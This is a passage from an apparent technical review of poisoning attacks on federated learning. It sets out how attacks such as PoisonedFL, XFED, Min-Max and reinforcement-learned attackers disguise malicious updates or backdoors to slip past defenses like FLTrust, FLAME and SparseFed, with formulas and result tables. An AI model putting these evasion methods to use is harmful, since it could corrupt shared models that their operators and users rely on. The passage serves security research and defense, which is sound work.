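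To disguise the update, the attacker then alternately shrinks the pill and enlarges everything else until the update's cosine similarity with the average clean update is as high as that of the attacker's best-aligned clean update. After that, the attacker scales the whole update until its distance from the average is within the range of the clean updates' distances.

#### Why the poisoned update scores like an honest one

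Guo and colleagues plotted the cosine between client updates and FLTrust's server update over training. The unmodified attacks often produced negative cosines, which FLTrust turns into a weight of zero. With the pill, the malicious updates' cosines stayed positive throughout, and their angles to the server update were similar to or smaller than those of honest clients.

A rough model shows how this can happen. Suppose all honest updates have norm 1, a cosine of 0.2 with one another and a cosine of 0.3 with the server update. The attacker averages ten clean updates. Their individual differences partly cancel, so the average has a norm of only

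$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{9}{10}\times 0.2}\approx 0.53 ,$$

and its cosine with the server update is $0.3/0.53\approx 0.57$, nearly twice an honest client's. The attacker can spend that surplus on poison. If it adds poison perpendicular to both the average and the server update until the cosine with the average falls to 0.53, the trust score is $0.57\times0.53\approx 0.3$, the same as an honest client's, and 85% of the update's length is poison.

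The attacker's stopping rule leads to about the same point, because a single clean update also has a cosine of 0.53 with the average of the ten. A poisoned update that barely satisfies the rule therefore scores like an honest one, and an update with less poison scores higher. The extra training also helps the attacker, as Guo and colleagues found that the malicious update opposed the server update less with more extra epochs.

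#### Results, and one that does not fit the rule

Their tests had 50 clients (30 for CIFAR-10), all taking part in every round except where noted in the table. Each figure is the highest error under any of the tested attacks, on IID data.

| Test error (%) | Malicious | No attack | Worst attack without the pill | Worst attack with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 10.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 |
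| FLTrust, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10.4 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| FLTrust, Fashion-MNIST, 100 clients | 20% | 9.7 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 20% | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 20% | 49 | 52 | 87 |
| DnC, CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 20% | 44 | 51 | 54 |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 20% | 32.8 | 37.4 | 57.8 |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 20% | 33.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| DnC, CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 20% | 31.5 | 34.8 | 42.6 |

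On CIFAR-10 the pill broke FLTrust and FLAME. DnC limited the damage to about 10 points, although the attackers hadn't tailored the pill to it. None of the nine aggregation rules was norm clipping alone.

The Fashion-MNIST result for FLTrust is less certain. The 57.6% error came from the Trim attack with a pill, while the sign-flipping attack with a pill left FLTrust's error at 11.5%. With 100 clients and the same fraction of malicious clients, the Trim attack with a pill produced an error of 10.1%, lower than without the pill.

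The tests of the two adjustments raise another doubt. Under FLTrust, the Trim attack's error was 57.6% with both adjustments and 10.4% without the distance adjustment. But the distance adjustment only multiplies the whole update by a constant. This doesn't change the update's cosine with the server update, and FLTrust rescales every update to the server update's norm before averaging, so the averaged vector doesn't change either. Something else must have differed between the runs. Guo and colleagues report the most damaging of six ways of choosing the pill over time, so both this choice and random variation could have contributed.

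The pill did more damage than Neurotoxin's masking in 24 of 28 comparisons on two of the untargeted attacks. However, Neurotoxin was designed to make backdoors last, so these results provide little evidence of how well it does that.

#### A defender who knows about the pill

Guo and colleagues then tried a defender who knows the method. Their rule, DSTrust, divides FLTrust's score by the distance between the client's update $u_i$ and the server update $g_0$:

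$$\text{score}_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\cos(u_i, g_0)}{\|u_i-g_0\|}\Big).$$

On Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients, DSTrust's error was 10.8% without an attack and at most 12.7% under any of the four attacks without a pill. Adding the pill raised the error to 62.9% under the Trim attack and to between 12.9% and 16.7% under the other three. On non-IID data, the Min-Max attack with a pill raised the error to 32.7%.

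DSTrust is a poor adaptation because it still scores the whole vector, and dividing by distance can favor the attacker. In the rough model above, an unpoisoned average of ten clean updates lies 0.82 from a server update of norm 1, while a single honest update lies 1.18 from it. The average would receive 1.9 times an honest client's weight under FLTrust and 2.7 times under DSTrust.

### Checking each layer separately

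A defender could instead test each layer separately. Zhuang and colleagues did this by running Multi-Krum on every layer, and their attack got past it without any new adaptation. On IID data, backdoor accuracy was 87% on ResNet18 and 95% on VGG19. On non-IID data it was 52% and 64%, which suggests some benefit, since whole-model Multi-Krum had allowed averages of 90% and 76%. The poisoned last layer was easy to distinguish from honest ones, but the critical convolutional layers, which carried the backdoor, were close to their honest counterparts.

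A stricter test than Multi-Krum might do better, but attackers using AutoAdapt have already met, or narrowly missed, stricter limits on every layer. Separate limits also leave the attacker a little room in each layer, which adds up over the whole model, as HIDRA showed with chunks of 1,000 parameters.

A layer-wise score would also have trouble detecting a pill, because a pill runs through every layer. In the largest layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, the pill takes up 250 of 125,000 weights, or 0.2%, the same share as in the whole network. The connections that the attacker pushes toward zero make up about 12% of that layer and might be easier to detect.

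Computation is not the main obstacle to checking every parameter individually, although Guo and colleagues argue that it would require too much. The median and trimmed mean already check each parameter with modest computation, yet in their tests on IID Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients, the pill raised the median's error to as much as 58% and trimmed mean's to 31%.

### SparseFed applies only the largest changes

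Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, try to use the attacker's choice of coordinates against it. They reason that an attacker moves the model in different directions from most honest clients, so the coordinates it needs will rarely be among those that change most. In each round the server does the following:

1. It clips every update to a norm limit and averages the results.
2. It adds the average to a memory of changes it has not yet applied.
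3. It applies only the $k$ largest entries of the memory to the global model and resets those entries to zero.

SparseFed's full rule also uses momentum. The server needs only the sum of the clipped updates, so unlike FLTrust or FLAME, SparseFed doesn't have to inspect each client's update separately.

Its theoretical support is a bound on how far an attacker can move the final model. Let $\rho$ be the attacker's contribution per round, $\Lambda$ the sum of the learning rates over training, $d$ the number of parameters, and $c$ a constant that limits how much each gradient entry changes when the model moves. Without sparsification the bound is

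$$\Lambda\,(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\rho ,$$

and with SparseFed it is

$$\Lambda\,(1+wc)^{\Lambda}(\rho+2\gamma),\qquad w=\min(d,2k),$$

where $\gamma$ bounds the size of the changes that the server leaves out in a round. Applying fewer coordinates reduces the number of ways in which an early error can grow later.

The theorem may explain why sparsification helps, but its bound is still too large to be a usable guarantee. With 7 million parameters, $k=50{,}000$, $\Lambda=1$ and $c=\tfrac14$ (the value the paper derives for a single-layer network), the factor in front drops from 1.75 million to about 25,000, and the bound improves only if $\gamma$ is less than about 35 times $\rho$. The proof also measures the attacker's contribution by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, while clipping limits its length. For 7 million parameters, the sum can be more than 2,600 times the length.

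The experimental results are more encouraging. Panda and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 clients, with 100 participating per round and 2% of all clients malicious. They tested six attacks, including an adaptive one, and report that SparseFed cut attack accuracy by over 97% on FEMNIST and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 1%.

Neurotoxin is a natural test of SparseFed because it avoids the coordinates with the largest changes, and SparseFed applies only those changes. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SparseFed, found that the defense weakened their Neurotoxin attack on the Reddit task but did not entirely stop it.

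The server's memory may explain the remainder. Suppose the server applies only the largest of three coordinates each round and keeps the others in memory. Honest clients add 0.5 to the first coordinate each round, and an attacker adds 0.06 to the third. The server applies the first coordinate for eight rounds while the third accumulates in memory. In the ninth round the third reaches 0.54, and the server applies all of it, so sparsification has delayed the attacker's change without reducing it. Honest clients' changes to the third coordinate could cancel the attacker's as it accumulates, but an attacker can avoid this by picking coordinates that nobody else uses.

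Sparsification could even help an attacker who concentrates its update. Suppose 10% of the sampled clients put values ten times the usual size into the same 1% of coordinates, as in the last row of the opening table but in directions unrelated to the honest ones. After averaging, those coordinates move by about the size of one honest entry. If honest updates have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, they partly cancel out, and a typical coordinate moves by only about 0.4 of that size. The server would then apply the altered coordinates among the first. In this example, clipping to the honest norm would shrink the malicious updates by only about 30%, which still leaves the altered coordinates ahead.

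## Attacks that do not know which defense is in place

Because honest updates differ from one another, an attacker can hide among them without knowing which defense the server uses. If a malicious update is no farther from the honest average than honest updates are, most defenses cannot reject it without also rejecting honest updates. This limits the damage in any one round, so newer attacks repeat the same small malicious change for thousands of rounds.

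### Hiding inside the spread of honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides one parameter at a time. Let $\bar u_j$ be the average of parameter $j$ across honest updates and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. Every malicious client sends

$$u_j = \bar u_j \pm z\,\sigma_j$$

with a small $z$. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, ran the attack with $z = 0.74$. If honest values follow a bell curve, 23% of honest clients then lie even farther out on the same side.

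Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, compare whole updates instead. In both attacks, all malicious clients send $u = \bar u + \gamma p$, as in the adaptive attack on DnC, where $p$ is a harmful direction of length 1. Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which

$$\max_i \|u-u_i\| \le \max_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\| ,$$

so the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum adds up squared distances:

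$$\sum_i \|u-u_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|u_i-u_j\|^2 .$$

The Min-Sum condition limits the malicious update to being no farther from the honest average $\bar u$ than the farthest honest update is. For any vector $x$ and $n$ honest updates $u_j$, $\sum_j\|x-u_j\|^2 = n\|x-\bar u\|^2+\sum_j\|u_j-\bar u\|^2$. The last term does not depend on $x$, so it cancels from both sides of the condition.

Suppose four honest clients send the updates $(4,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(3,0)$. Their average is $(3,1)$, each update is at distance 1 from it, and each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.71. The largest distance between any two updates is 2.

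| Attack | Malicious update | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, $z=0.74$ | $(2.48, 0.48)$ | 0.74 |
| Min-Sum | $(2.05, 0.68)$ | 1.00 |
| Min-Max | $(2.03, 0.68)$ | 1.03 |

One malicious client using Min-Sum changes the average of all five updates to $(2.81, 0.94)$. The model still moves in the right direction, but about 6% less far.

How much harm this does depends on how well honest clients agree. In the simple model used for FLAME, where honest updates have a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with one another and here length 1, the average of many honest updates has length $\sqrt{\rho}$, and each lies about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ from it. A malicious fraction $\delta$ at that distance, pushing straight back, leaves plain averaging with progress of

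$$\sqrt{\rho}-\delta\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

With 20% malicious clients, training slows by 40% when $\rho=0.2$ and reverses only when $\rho$ is below about 0.04. Non-IID data lowers $\rho$, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that older attacks were less effective when honest clients' data was more alike.

These attacks are weaker when the attacker has to estimate the honest updates. Xie and colleagues tested fake clients that had no real data and trained on images reconstructed from earlier global models. With these clients, FLTrust's error on MNIST under the Min-Max attack was 3.7%, compared with 12.6% when the attackers saw every honest update.

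### Why equal pushes add up

Let $b$ be the distance that malicious clients move the global model in each round. If they push in the same direction for $T$ rounds, the pushes add up to $Tb$. If the directions are random, the squared length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_t b_t\Big\|^2 = Tb^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\langle b_s,b_t\rangle .$$

The inner products average out to zero, so the distance is about $b\sqrt{T}$. After 6,000 rounds, pushing in a fixed direction covers a distance of $6{,}000b$, while pushing in random directions covers about $77b$.

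Older attacks fall between these extremes, because they work out a new update each round. Xie and colleagues measured how often the entries of a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next, on MNIST with trimmed mean. If each entry changes sign with probability $f$ and keeps its size, the distance after many rounds is about

$$b\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-f}{f}} .$$

| Share of signs reversed each round | Distance after 6,000 rounds, in pushes |
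|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 232 |
| 35% | 106 |
| 50% | 77 |

Fang and colleagues' attack reversed around 10% of signs in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40% and the model recovered. MPAF, Cao and Gong's fake-client attack, reversed more than 35% throughout, although it always pulls the model toward the same target. This is probably because once a parameter overshoots its target value, the next malicious update pulls it back.

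Honest clients also pull the model back. If they undo a share $\kappa$ of the drift in each round, pushing by $b$ in the same direction every round moves the model at most $b/\kappa$, while pushing in random directions leaves it about $b/\sqrt{2\kappa}$ away. With $\kappa$ at 1%, those distances are $100b$ and about $7b$. Repeated pushes still move the model farther than a single push, but the total drift has a limit, which is lower when the attacker controls fewer clients.

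### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues built their attack, PoisonedFL, around a fixed direction. The attacker runs fake clients with no training data, sees only the global models that the server sends out, and does not know the aggregation rule.

1. Before the attack, it draws a random sign, plus or minus one, for every parameter. All fake clients use this sign vector $s$ in every round.
2. In each round, it takes the last change $g$ to the global model and subtracts its own previous update, rescaled to the length of $g$. The absolute values of the remainder, scaled to length 1, form a vector $v$. This is a guess at how strongly honest clients change each parameter.
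3. Every fake client sends the update whose $j$-th entry is $c\,\|g\|\,v_j s_j$.
4. The attacker counts the parameters that have moved in the direction of $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If chance alone could explain the count (at the 1% level), it assumes that the server has been filtering out its updates and multiplies $c$ by 0.7.

The factor $c$ starts at 8 and never falls below 0.5. Suppose $s=(1,-1)$, the fake clients last sent $(3,-4)$, and the global model changed by $(0.8, 0.6)$. Rescaled to length 1, the malicious update is $(0.6,-0.8)$. Subtracting it from the global change leaves $(0.2, 1.4)$, so $v$ is about $(0.14, 0.99)$ and, with $c=8$, the next malicious update is $(1.1,-7.9)$. This update is largest in the second parameter, which honest clients seem to be moving in the opposite direction.

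The test in step 4 is very sensitive. If the server rejects all the attacker's updates, about half the parameters match $s$ by chance, because $s$ is random. With a million parameters, the test passes if 50.12% of them match. The attacker can therefore learn from the public global model that the server is accepting some of its updates, but not how many.

#### Results by defense

The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones (16.7% of the total). The server sampled 10% of the clients in each round and trained for thousands of rounds, including 6,000 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the test error without an attack, under the strongest of seven older attacks, and under PoisonedFL. Five of the seven older attacks had access to every genuine client's updates.

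| Test error (%) | Norm clipping | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 31 / 90 | 3 / 13 / 89 | 3 / 4 / 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 / 44 / 86 | 17 / 21 / 88 | 16 / 19 / 72 |
| Purchase | 8 / 26 / 71 | 21 / 65 / 67 | 12 / 22 / 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 / 90 / 90 | 35 / 47 / 89 | 38 / 43 / 80 |

Of these combinations, only FLAME on Purchase kept the global model useful. That model moved a total distance of 66, compared with 339 under norm clipping and 391 under FLTrust. Six different random sign vectors gave similar results on CIFAR-10, so the attack doesn't depend on a particular choice of vector.

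Yang and colleagues and Cao and Gong tested clipping only with fixed limits, against attacks on main-task accuracy. Xie and colleagues instead set the limit in each round to the average norm of the honest updates, which a real server could only approximate, but this limit was still too loose. With a sixth of the sampled clients malicious, each honest client must move the model in the opposite direction by at least a fifth of the limit to stop the drift. A limit that follows honest norms may also help the attacker, because honest updates tend to get larger as the model gets worse.

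The result does not carry over to a phone deployment with very few malicious clients. If honest clients undo 1% of the drift per round, a malicious fraction of 16.7% can shift the model by up to about 17 times the clipping limit, but a fraction of 0.01% can shift it by only a hundredth of the limit. Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine ones. At 5%, PoisonedFL broke every defense except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

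The results for FLAME need caution because Xie and colleagues describe it as clustering clients' whole models by cosine similarity, with no mention of clipping or noise. On the Purchase dataset, 44% of malicious updates got past this filter and 32% got past Multi-Krum.

FLTrust's failure is the hardest to explain. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, and with 100,000 parameters its cosine similarity with the server update is typically about 0.003. If 24 malicious clients had that score and 120 honest ones scored 0.3, the malicious clients would hold 0.2% of the weight. Xie and colleagues' average trust scores on Purchase instead give them about 19%. Either the malicious scores rose to the honest level, or the honest scores collapsed. Averages over the whole run cannot distinguish these cases, because honest updates may have low similarity to the server's once the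 model is ruined. The scores from the rounds before the breakdown would show how the attack began.

#### Defenses built against PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack. One defense counts how often the signs in each client's update change between rounds and removes clients whose signs never change. The fake clients escaped this check on CIFAR-10 by reversing about 8% of their signs, chosen at random each round, and giving those entries tiny values. Another defense, which looks for clients that send nearly identical updates, failed once each fake client added its own random noise with a norm about 1.2 times that of the original update.

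The last attempt rescaled the model's total change since the start of training to a preset length. This lowered the error on Purchase, but the error stayed high because rescaling doesn't alter the direction of that change.

### XFED: attackers that never communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients share a sign vector and a controller. In XFED, Mouri and colleagues remove both, and each infected device computes its update as follows:

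1. It trains normally and obtains a clean result $\phi$.
2. For each parameter, it takes the last eight changes to the global model and computes their median and their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median).
3. It adds four times the deviation to the median for every parameter. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$.
4. It sends $\phi - \mu\,\phi/\|\phi\|$.

For three past changes $(0.3, 0.1)$, $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.2,-0.1)$, the medians are 0.2 and 0.1 and the deviations are 0.1 and 0. The vector is therefore $(0.6, 0.1)$, and $\mu$ is about 0.61.

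The attack's effect depends on what $\phi$ is. Mouri and colleagues call it a model update, which would mean that each attacker shortens or reverses its own update. But their formulas define $\phi$ as the whole local model after training, so step 4 shrinks every weight toward zero. For example, a client whose clean model is $(3,4)$ would send about $(2.64, 3.51)$.

The whole-model version would explain how attackers can cooperate without communicating. All clients start the round from the same global model, so their local models are nearly parallel and the attackers all push in nearly the same direction every round. This version also fits the damage better. If attackers making up 20% of clients only reversed their own updates, they could turn a plain average backwards only when $\mu$ exceeded five times the length of a client's update. But when the global changes follow a bell-shaped distribution,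 $\mu$ is at most about three times the length of a typical global change, which is normally shorter than a client's update.

Mouri and colleagues ran PoisonedFL for comparison. The table shows the drop in main-task accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training, with 20% of all clients malicious or fake. Every client took part in every round except on EMNIST, where the server sampled 500 of 50,000 clients each round.

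| Accuracy loss (points), XFED / PoisonedFL | Plain average | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81.4 / 83.6 | 12.5 / 4.7 | 79.2 / 3.6 | 7.4 / 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5 / 62.4 | 21.9 / 3.5 | 67.5 / 8.9 | 8.8 / 6.1 |
| Purchase | 67.5 / 72.2 | 17.5 / 4.7 | 52.9 / 3.8 | 8.8 / 3.2 |
| EMNIST | 60.9 / 58.7 | 15.6 / 20.4 | 68.0 / 6.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 |

FLTrust withstood both attacks, but a skewed root dataset weakened it. When 90% of the root examples on Purchase came from one class, accuracy without an attack fell from 74% to 60%, and XFED's damage rose from 9 to 17 points.

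PoisonedFL looks far weaker here than in its designers' tests, where it raised FLAME's error on MNIST from 3% to 89%. Mouri and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to parameter settings and say that it does not work well with small federations. Training length probably matters too. They trained for 275 rounds on MNIST, compared with Xie and colleagues' 6,000, and an attack that relies on accumulation needs many rounds. If the shorter training weakened the attack, their results do not show that FLTrust would withstand a longer one.

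XFED's success against FLAME is weak evidence that it would defeat the defense as published. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as a filter that drops updates too far from the global model, and they don't mention the published defense's clustering, clipping or noise. XFED sets $\mu$ to keep that distance ordinary, so such a filter should let its updates through.

In a test of extreme settings, raising the multiplier in step 3 from 4 to 100 cut the damage to a plain average from 81 points to 10, which is also puzzling. A plain average has no filter to catch such a long update, so the larger push should do at least as much harm.

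The assumption that every client sees every global model matters for phones. On EMNIST, the server sampled 1% of clients per round, so each client trained about once in 100 rounds. If the server sent the model only to sampled clients, a single device would need roughly 900 rounds to see eight changes, and each change would cover about 100 rounds of training.

### Poisoning with updates near the boundary

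In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort defenses by the boundary of the region of updates they accept. Defenses with a hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum, drop every update outside it. Those with a semi-soft boundary give suspicious updates less weight, and those with a soft boundary reduce the influence of such updates smoothly. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, has a version for each type, so the attacker seems to need at least a guess about the kind of defense in use.

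For hard boundaries, the attacker takes the previous global update $w_c$ as the center of the region and looks for updates $w_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(1-\cos(w_i,w_c)+\gamma\,\|w_i-w_c\|\Big),$$

with a cosine above some threshold and a distance of at least $M$ from the center. It then reverses the signs of some positive and negative entries at random rates.

The sign reversals must cause most of the damage. Without them, the best solution is the last global update, lengthened or shortened by $M$. For $w_c=(3,4)$ and $M=1$, the attacker would send $(3.6, 4.8)$ or $(2.4, 3.2)$, and either would help training if the last global update did. Reversing a share $q$ of equally large entries lowers the cosine with $w_c$ to $1-2q$, so reversing 10% of them still leaves it at 0.8.

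The tests used 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, with 10% sampled in each of 2,000 rounds. Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controlled fewer than half of the clients, which makes their numbers hard to compare with other results. Each cell gives the test error under the strongest of six older attacks, then under BAPerturb.

| Test error (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
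|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 10 / 69 | 30 / 50 | 74 / 90 |
| DnC | 4 / 49 | 31 / 43 | 57 / 85 |
| Multi-Krum | 6 / 14 | 34 / 13 | 90 / 46 |
| FLAME | 1 / 2 | 10 / 11 | 77 / 18 |

FLAME resisted BAPerturb on all three datasets. The 77% error on CIFAR-10 came from FedPerturb, an older attack that alters a few chosen parameters. RoseAgg, a newer rule that lowers the weight of suspicious updates, also kept error at 20% or less under BAPerturb, but FedPerturb raised its error on Fashion-MNIST to 49%. Zhao and colleagues tested neither FLTrust nor norm clipping alone.

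DnC did much worse here than in its designers' tests on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, and uneven data may explain part of the difference. But Zhao and colleagues describe their Dirichlet parameter the opposite way from the usual convention, so it is unclear how uneven the clients' data was.

### What each attacker needs, and what ignorance costs

| Attack | Honest updates | Data on its own clients | Past global models | The server's rule | Coordination |
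|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, Min-Sum | Seen or estimated | Needed for the estimate | No | No | Yes |
| PoisonedFL | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| XFED | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BAPerturb | Own clients' only | Yes | Last change | Probably its type | Yes |

Not knowing the rule barely weakened PoisonedFL against norm clipping. On CIFAR-10, fake clients that always sent enormous updates did about as much damage as those that adjusted the size of their updates, because the server scaled both down to the same limit. Size mattered against rules that discard whole updates, such as Multi-Krum, where the adjustment in step 4 made the attack much more effective.

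A few studies compare attackers who know the defense with attackers who do not. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Purchase, Fang and colleagues' attack, which used the aggregation rule and every honest update, raised trimmed mean's error to 70%, while PoisonedFL raised it to 54%. In Mouri and colleagues' tests on MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered trimmed mean's accuracy by 21 points and XFED lowered it by 15. PoisonedFL did more damage than the better-informed attacks in most of Xie and colleagues' other tests, but those attacks lacked its fixed direction, so the results are weak evidence about the value of the information. Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on FLAME, where the backdoor attacker kept at least two thirds of its success without knowing the rule.

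Knowing which defense is in place should help an attacker most against FLTrust. The strongest sideways push in the earlier calculation needs a cosine of about 0.6 with the server update, and none of these attacks estimates that update. An attacker with some clean data could estimate it and point the rest of its own update in one fixed direction throughout training.

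## Attackers that learn a strategy by reinforcement learning

PoisonedFL pushes the model in one random direction for thousands of rounds, because its fake clients know neither the server's rule nor which update would do the most harm. An attacker who knows the rule can instead simulate the whole federated system and learn there which update to send in each situation. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a function from situations to actions) by trial and error to maximize total reward. *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2021) proposed an early version, which *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) developed into a full untargeted attack.

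### An attack as a sequence of decisions

The attacker acts only in rounds where the server selects at least one of its clients. At each such step, the problem has three parts:

- The state is the current global model and the set of malicious clients in the round.
- The action is the set of updates those clients send.
- The reward is the rise in the global model's loss between this step and the next one.

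With $G_\tau$ for the global model at step $\tau$ and $f$ for the average loss over all clients' data, the rewards of $H$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\big(f(G_{\tau+1})-f(G_\tau)\big)=f(G_H)-f(G_0).$$

The attacker cares only about the damage to the final model. Suppose one update raises the loss by 0.5, but honest clients undo 0.4 of that before the attacker's next turn. Another raises it by 0.3, and honest clients undo 0.1. An attacker who looks one round ahead prefers the first update, but repeating it for ten turns raises the loss by 1, while repeating the second raises it by 2.

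A network's full parameters are too large a state and too large an action for this kind of training. Li, Sun and Zheng reduce the state to the last hidden layer plus the number of malicious clients in the round. They reduce the action to three numbers, $E$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. Starting from the global model $G$, the attacker takes $E$ steps of gradient ascent on

$$(1-\lambda)\,F(w)+\lambda\cos(w-G,\ \bar u),$$

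where $F$ is the loss on the attacker's estimate of the clients' data and $\bar u$ its estimate of the average honest update. It then sends $\gamma(w-G)$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the update closer to the honest direction.

Li, Sun and Zheng set $\lambda$ to zero against every defense except FLTrust, so in most of their tests the policy chose only the number of steps and the length. The attack therefore closely resembles the projected gradient ascent that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, but with settings that change from round to round. Explicit boosting, one of the fixed attacks in the comparison, is of the same type, with five steps and a multiplier of five. The paper doesn't test the best fixed pair of settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reacting to the state and how much from finding better settings.

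### Building the simulator

The attacker knows the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of clients, the share sampled per round and the length of training. It doesn't see honest clients' data or updates. The attack has three overlapping phases:

1. For the first 100 rounds, the malicious clients send no poisoned updates and reconstruct training data from the global models. If two models $k$ rounds apart differ by $G_{\text{old}}-G_{\text{new}}$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the average gradient was about $(G_{\text{old}}-G_{\text{new}})/(\eta k)$. The attacker starts with random images and labels and adjusts them until their gradient points the same way. Another network, trained on the attacker's own images, removes noise from the results.
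2. For the first 400 rounds, the attacker trains its policy in a simulator. Simulated honest clients draw their data from the reconstructed images and the attacker's own, and a simulated server applies the real server's rule.
3. From round 100 on, the malicious clients attack with the latest version of the policy.

For example, if the global model moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.98, 1.01)$ in two rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, the estimated gradient is $(1, -0.5)$.

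### Results against Krum, the median and FLTrust

The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round for 1,000 rounds. They compared the learned attack with three fixed attacks, including Fang and colleagues'. Unlike the learned attack, two of the three had access to honest clients' updates. The accuracies below are approximate, except those for CIFAR-10.

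| Defense | Dataset | Main-task accuracy under the learned attack | Fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | MNIST | 10% | Weaker |
| Krum | EMNIST, 47 classes | 2% | Weaker |
| Krum | CIFAR-10, IID | 9.5% | Weaker |
| Norm clipping, then median | MNIST | 50% on average | Accuracy fell, then recovered |
| FLTrust, attacker has the root dataset | EMNIST | 50% | Little effect |
| FLTrust, attacker lacks the root dataset | EMNIST | Little effect | Little effect |

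Random client sampling explains part of the damage to the clipped median. When the server samples ten of 100 clients and 20 of the 100 are malicious, about 2.5% of rounds include at least five malicious clients, and a median cannot protect a round in which half the updates are malicious. In one run this happened around round 200. Accuracy dropped sharply under every attack, but it recovered quickly under the fixed attacks and stayed low under the learned one. The server could avoid many such rounds by sampling more clients.

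The attack still worked with eight malicious clients out of 100 but failed with seven. The threshold may be this sharp partly by chance, because Li, Sun and Zheng reused the same random selection of clients across attacks.

Their paper lists FLTrust among the defenses that the attack defeats, but its supplement supports this only when the attacker has the root dataset or that dataset is unrepresentative. An attacker with the root dataset can raise the loss on everyone's data while lowering it on the 100 root examples, so FLTrust accepts updates that make the model worse. Cao and colleagues' adaptive attack likewise assumed that the attacker knew the server update. The root dataset stays on the server, so a real attacker would probably have to break into the server to get either. Without that access, the learned attack had little effect as long as the root dataset was representative. When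 30% of the root examples came from one class, even an attacker without access did significant, though unstable, damage. Cao and colleagues had found the same weakness with a much simpler attack.

Compressing the action also limits the attacker. On a toy problem with a 28-parameter network, Li, Sun and Zheng let the policy choose all 28 numbers of the update. Accuracy fell from 100% to 68.9% under both FLTrust (with known root data) and the clipped median. The paper calls 68.9% the worst possible value for that problem. When the policy chose only two numbers, accuracy stayed at 100% under FLTrust and fell to 88% under the clipped median. FLTrust therefore has weaknesses that the three-number attack can't exploit, but nobody has shown that a policy can find them in a network with millions of parameters.

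### Errors in the simulator

Li, Sun and Zheng bound the damage an attacker loses by training on imperfect data. Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction, $D$ the largest distance between the estimated data distribution and any honest client's, and $L$, $L_v$ and $L_z$ constants that limit how fast the loss, the attacker's future reward and the gradients can change. The loss in total reward is at most

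$$2H(1-\delta)D\,\big[(L+L_v)L_z\eta+2L\big].$$

The last term of this bound grows with $H$ and doesn't contain the learning rate $\eta$, so shrinking $\eta$ as $1/\sqrt H$ doesn't limit the bound's growth to $\sqrt H$, contrary to the paper's conclusion. For 900 rounds, 20% malicious clients, $L=1$ and a tiny error of $D=0.01$, that term alone is about 29, while a model that guesses randomly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. A tighter proof could probably remove most of this term, since the rewards cancel between steps and errors in measuring the loss should matter only at the start and end. But the theorem also assumes plain averaging, full participation and a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover the defenses or the networks in the experiments.

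The experiments are more favorable to the attacker. On MNIST, an attacker that skipped reconstruction and trained on its 200 real images held accuracy at 20% or less, compared with under 10% for the full method. An attacker with no labeled images still beat the fixed attacks. A rough simulator seems to be enough when the policy only has to choose two numbers. However, results varied widely between policies trained with different random seeds.

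Computing time is a bigger obstacle for larger models. With a small network, reconstruction took up to two hours and policy training up to eight, which fits into a 20-hour federated run with 72-second rounds. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Li, Sun and Zheng skipped reconstruction because it was too slow, and policy training alone took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, as long as the entire federated run. They expect parallel simulation to shorten this, and an attacker that knows the setup in advance could start early.

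### Learned backdoors

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, apply the approach to backdoors. The reward is now the negative of a weighted sum of the losses on clean and backdoor examples. The policy sets six numbers per round in two stages:

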